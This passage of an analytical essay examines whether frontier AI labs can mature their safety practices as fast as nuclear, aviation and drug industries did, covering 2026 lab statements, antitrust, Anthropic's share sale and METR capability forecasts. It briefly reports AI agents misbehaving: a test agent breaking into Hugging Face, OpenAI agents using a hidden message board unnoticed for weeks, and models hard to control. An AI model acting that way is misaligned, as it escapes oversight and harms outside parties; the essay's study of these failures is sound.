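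Nate Soares, who also signed, makes a more careful argument in So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Soares does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than a competitor. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. On this view, Anthropic's lobbying for a slower race matters more than its filters.

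Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic's policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now. Khlaaf also thinks the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that had served its marketing.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that the strategy can work. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* quotes a letter to former colleagues in which Zarkesh says of rival labs that "it is difficult to lead them by example" after alienating them. Zarkesh credits Anthropic's research and Amodei's concern, but thinks the company is too hostile to OpenAI, and recalls having been "far too cynical" about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This is one person's impression, formed partly in conversations after leaving, but it raises a practical problem. INPO's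 inspectors could carry good ideas from plant to plant because utilities lent them to one another, and rival labs have no similar arrangement.

### What labs did and what they said in 2026

During the second half of 2026, labs, their staff and their leaders produced a great many warnings. The table separates these from actions.

| Event | Action or statement |
|---|---|
| July: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a letter | Statement |
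| September: an Anthropic researcher resigns | Action by one person; the charges against the labs are statements |
| September: leaders of the main labs call for a slower pace | Statement |
| September: OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models | Action, but outsiders have only the company's word for it |
| September: subscribers sue four companies | Action by customers; their claims are untested |
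| November: staff doubt that internal models are safe to release | Statement, made anonymously |
| November: Anthropic sells shares to the public | Action |

In their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but asked nothing of their employers. Jacob Coxon went further in September by resigning from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its policy on when to slow down, which by then no longer committed it to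 slowing down on its own.

Amodei called for a slower pace the same month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

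A compulsory wait would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because every American lab would have to wait. But 60 to 90 days is short compared with the more than three months METR took to reach its verdicts on Anthropic's July models. At that speed, a lab could be building its next model before outsiders had finished judging the last one.

OpenAI's pause in training is the best evidence of restraint, since pausing costs the company money and delays its research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI also told reporters it had discussed pausing development with Anthropic, Google and others. The article also reports suspicions that the companies want to write their own rules and to look cautious before selling shares. Even if those suspicions are right, a pause reduces risk while it lasts, but a company may end it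 once it no longer needs to improve its reputation.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Talks of this kind carry legal risk because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreed pause in training resembles such an agreement. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, which makes the claim harder to win. A private deal to stop training would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

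Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing incident reports, but it would be much less reassuring to a lab about to forgo billions of dollars on the understanding that its rivals would do the same.

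Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because companies can also agree to be less careful. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on small tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, when they could have competed to clean the exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement. If AI labs were given an exemption, someone outside the companies would need to check that their agreements raised safety standards.

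### Pressure from inside and from shareholders

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back, though neither reply was a firm commitment. Anonymous accounts are hard to weigh, but staff who see the models every day are better placed to judge than almost anyone else, and a mature organisation would want to know how many of them agree.

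Anthropic had sold its shares five days earlier. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff and others told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

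Public investors can strengthen or weaken safety. Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and securities law punishes companies that mislead shareholders, so managers have another reason to be honest about safety failures. But quarterly results also give managers a target to meet, and the airlines Madsen studied had more accidents when they were close to their targets. The trustees who can choose most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company. That puts them in a better position than most boards to accept a bad quarter, but they have not yet had to defend an expensive delay to shareholders who bought at the peak price.

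## Is the history of older industries a fair guide to AI?

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In autumn 2026 he quit and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports his view that labs should operate like the aviation or nuclear industry, with layers of redundant safeguards so that an ordinary human error doesn't become a disaster.

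This advice assumes that a lab is similar enough to an airline or a nuclear plant for the same arrangements to work. That assumption holds up fairly well for how organisations fail, but is much weaker for how long they have to improve.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works commonly acknowledge large differences: AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, it changes unusually fast, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows which policies would probably fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, but predicting how fast labs will mature requires AI to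 resemble the older industries at least in whatever made their reforms fast or slow.

### Why labs might mature faster

AI labs can start from safety systems that older industries have already designed. When NASA opened its confidential reporting system in 1976, nobody knew whether pilots would trust it with their names. Labs can now study what happened. Kroll and colleagues think such lessons carry over because they concern organisations more than machines. They call real AI systems "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They point out that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified, so a model's good test scores don't show that the people, tools and monitoring around it are safe.

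A design saves a lab the work of inventing a system, but not the years of using it. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. They studied the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and found four causes of drift:

- pressure to produce
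- a habit of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety
- a division of labour that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them
- overseers who grow too close to the industry

Barkett and colleagues see all four at work in the frontier labs, which they call "adolescent institutions". However, all three of their cases ended in disaster. Many organisations under the same pressures may have avoided one, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly, as the researchers acknowledge.

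They also propose a way to tell drift from learning. A lab that is learning would change its policy in response to new safety information, while a drifting lab would loosen it in response to competitors' moves. By this test, OpenAI was learning when it responded to the Hugging Face break-in by telling staff to pause activities after unresolved alerts. The clauses that let labs relax safeguards when a rival does the same are closer to drift, although no lab is known to have used one.

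The small number of frontier labs is another apparent advantage, since their heads could fit in one room, as INPO's 26 chief executives did. But the group may not stay small. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, notes that by early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter calling for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly describes a few companies' dominance of chip production as temporary, and says that smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips to China on a large scale. A safety agreement among five labs would therefore be most useful in its first few years.

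Software is also quicker to fix than an aircraft. Airlines can take years to fit a new alarm across a fleet, whereas a lab can cut off internet access for all its tests in a day. A lab can record almost everything its models do, but a record helps only if somebody reads it. Agents at OpenAI used their message board for weeks before the right people understood what it was. A lab also cannot repair a model that outsiders have already downloaded. Hatz's review notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

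AI can do some of that reading. Claude reviewed 9.2 million records in Anthropic's search for past incidents, far more than a human team could have managed. Tasks that need judgement are harder for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Later models may do better, but for now AI is weak at working out how to test the next model, one of the tasks labs would most like to hand over.

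Many lab employees already worry about the risks. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed the employees' letter on pacing AI development, according to Scott. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. This is an advantage, since nobody has to persuade these employees that a catastrophe is possible. But engineers also saw the danger before the Challenger launch, and their managers overruled them through the proper procedures, so staff awareness helps only when the organisation gives worried engineers some power over the schedule.

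The labs' written policies also reflect little of this concern. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. xAI received one of the better scores, 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

### Why they might take longer

Researchers call organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, "high-reliability organisations". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists some of their habits, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. Those habits are easier to acquire where everyone agrees on what failure looks like, as air traffic controllers agree that two aircraft must not come too close. People disagree more about what counts as failure in AI. Robinson fears that AI agents could escape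 control and says the industry has not even defined "alignment", its term for training AI to respect human values. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of such future catastrophes as a distraction from the harm that AI systems cause now.

The disagreement matters less for everyday safety work than for long-term priorities. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about faulty medical software can agree that a test agent should not break into another company. Labs could build a reporting system around such events without settling the larger argument. They would find it much harder to agree on how much to spend on preventing a danger that half the experts consider imaginary.

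The worst AI outcomes are rare, and most of the victims would be people outside the labs. A pilot shares the passengers' risk on every flight and gets constant practice at noticing small errors. An AI researcher might share in a global catastrophe, but a one-time event gives no chance to learn from experience. Pharmaceuticals are a better precedent here than aviation, because the people who run a drug factory seldom take the drugs it makes. AI labs, like drug companies, may need more compulsion to operate safely than airlines did.

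Checklists work when people know the right steps in advance, so they suit some research badly. Nobody has a list of steps for discovering what a new model might do. If a lab copies a burdensome routine from another industry and the routine has no clear purpose, staff will learn to skip it, and they may then skip useful ones.

Several failures that labs disclosed in 2026 were mundane, such as missing filters and misconfigured tests at Anthropic and unmonitored tests at OpenAI. Before each test, staff could use a one-page checklist to check whether the network is closed, whether the monitoring is on and who can stop the run. This could catch such mistakes, though it would not make a model trustworthy.

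A more serious difficulty is that the product changes before people have absorbed the last lesson. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737 before the MAX, while a lab may replace its best model within months. Hatz suggests that even the most relevant historical comparison may shift faster than researchers can study it. Some lessons last longer than others. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack may become useless once every new model passes it, but a rule that an experiment stops if nobody answers an alert works just as well for the next model.

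Finally, much of the risk arises before a lab releases anything, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. This weakens the comparison with an airliner, which carries no passengers until the FAA has approved it. But older industries have precedents for controlling risk before or without a public release. The FDA can block a drug trial before it starts, and nuclear regulators oversee plants that are dangerous even though they are never sold to the public. Rules copied only from aircraft certification would take effect too late to control the risk inside an AI lab, but rules that borrowed from clinical trials or reactor operation could apply earlier.

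### Hostages of one another

Bhardwaj makes the most hopeful use of nuclear history in an October 2026 Live Science opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Bhardwaj says the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and argues that they should use the nuclear industry as a blueprint for regulating themselves before an incident ruins their reputations and brings legal consequences. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but thinks companies can act sooner.

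The word "hostages" covers two different pressures. For nuclear utilities it meant a shared fate, which gave each of them a reason to inspect the others. Bhardwaj also describes labs that feel compelled to follow when a rival pushes ahead recklessly, which gives them a reason to hurry. Labs feel the pressure to hurry every day, but shared disgrace remains hypothetical until there is a disaster. Even the utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. Most of them also did not compete for the same customers, so they lost little by lending inspectors to one another.

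The nuclear scheme also had three supports that AI companies lack, one of which was a strong regulator. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors to systems "decades in the making", including extensive oversight by national regulators and self-regulators.

American labs have only the White House accord, which is unenforceable. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) lists its promises of internal controls, dedicated oversight, external audits and board supervision. A safety body formed by the labs might draw some authority from the European officials who can restrict a model.

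AI companies also have no mutual insurer to reward the careful ones. Labs could set one up, but a catastrophic claim could exceed what a handful of companies could pay. Some of the works Hatz reviews draw on nuclear liability law, which often requires insurance or a government guarantee. An insurer would have more influence if the law required labs to buy cover.

The hardest support to reproduce is an agreed standard of good operation. INPO's inspectors came from other plants and knew what a well-run control room looked like. An engineer from one AI lab who inspected another would have no comparable standard for a well-run training experiment. Manheim and colleagues, cited by Hatz, stress that safety management has to allow for abilities that emerge in new models and for new forms of misuse. Any standard would therefore need frequent revision. Labs could start smaller by deciding in advance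 which events count as reportable incidents, as Ortega recommends in another work Hatz reviews. OpenAI might have recognised the warnings of May and June sooner if it had already made such a list.

Several nuclear start-ups are avoiding requests to join INPO, according to E&E News reporting cited by Futurism. If a body with more than forty years of experience cannot count on new companies to volunteer, an AI version would struggle more, because new AI companies appear far more often than new nuclear operators. Bhardwaj's proposal is a good reason for labs to begin sharing incidents and inspecting one another now, but nuclear history gives little reason to think they would punish a member that refused to improve.

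### How far AI moves between lessons

METR's measurements of AI progress give a rough idea of how quickly a lesson can go out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon". A model has a time horizon of eight hours if it succeeds on half the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months.

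The number of doublings in a period is its length in months divided by 3.6. Nine months contains 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by 2 to the power of 2.5, or about 6. The table applies this calculation to intervals from older industries, assuming the rate stays constant.

| Interval | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths to the 1938 drug law | 9 months | 2.5 | About 6 times |
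| TWA crash to the opening of ASRS | 16 months | 4.4 | About 22 times |
| FAA's safety management rule to airlines' compliance | About 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| INPO's main improvement in nuclear plants | About 10 years | 33 | About 10 billion times |

The last figure is absurd as a forecast. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and multiplying that by 10 billion gives a task that would take more than 30 million years. No such task exists, so the trend must stop or lose its meaning long before then. The shorter intervals are more realistic, but they also depend on the doubling rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from before the latest update, cites an older estimate of seven months per doubling. At that rate, sixteen months would contain only 2.3 doublings. The post predicted that the recent pace, about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November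 figure works out to the same tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

Task length does not measure danger, since a model might spend 100 hours on harmless bookkeeping or give a dangerous answer about a virus in ten seconds. The calculation shows only how much the technology advances while a lab is learning from an accident. If a lab takes sixteen months to turn an accident into a working safeguard, it should expect to use that safeguard on models very different from the one that had the accident.

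### The forecasts disagree

Whether history is a fair guide depends partly on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If they are right, labs have about a year, which is longer than Congress took to pass the 1938 drug law but shorter than the time from the TWA crash to the first confidential report.

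Much of the recent evidence for short timelines comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main result, that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

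Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, though the shortage could still become a problem later. Automated research alone is alarming enough for a lab's safety staff, because it could fill the company with agents whose work nobody has time to check.

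Forecasts that very capable AI will arrive soon also rely on overlapping evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project's dates and the doubling calculation should therefore not count as two independent warnings.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended ones, and METR's finding that models design poor evaluations fits that view. If they are right, society will absorb AI at closer to the speed of earlier technologies, and the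 history of aviation and medicine will be a much better guide.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies better to hospitals and law firms than to the labs. A hospital can take years to adopt a new system, which limits the harm as well as the benefit. A lab uses its own models immediately, often before anyone outside has seen them, and an agent that escapes from a test can cause harm before any customer has adopted the model. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. So even on their view, safety may have to improve faster inside the labs than in the rest of the economy.

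### Two ways to close the gap

If a hazard may arrive before the institutions that should manage it, people can speed up the institutions or slow down the technology. A lab that needs five years to mature would be ready for a hazard that is ten years away but not for one that is two years away, and cutting the work to four years changes neither result. To be ready for the earlier hazard, the lab would have to finish in under two years, or the industry would have to delay the hazard by more than three. A smaller speed-up combined with a shorter delay could also be enough. In practice a half-built system does some good, so modest improvements would help more than this example suggests, but they may still help little if the short forecasts are right.

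The quickest reforms in older industries were narrow, like the Navy's submarine programme, or had a law already in draft. A lab can copy the narrow reforms by starting with a few failures it can count, such as tests that run without monitoring. Rushing causes its own problems, because people take much longer to trust a policy than to write one.

Slowing the technology reduces the number of models that arrive between one safety lesson and the next. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, sixteen months would contain 2.2 doublings instead of 4.4. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than one doubling. A delay also helps only if people use it well. American hospitals spent years trying to reduce medical errors, with little success.

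The two approaches can work against each other. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes increases risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A lab with better monitoring might, for example, feel safe enough to run its agents with fewer restrictions. In the model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched, as the leading labs are. A lab can improve its reporting on its own, but it can slow the whole field only if its rivals slow down too or a government makes them.
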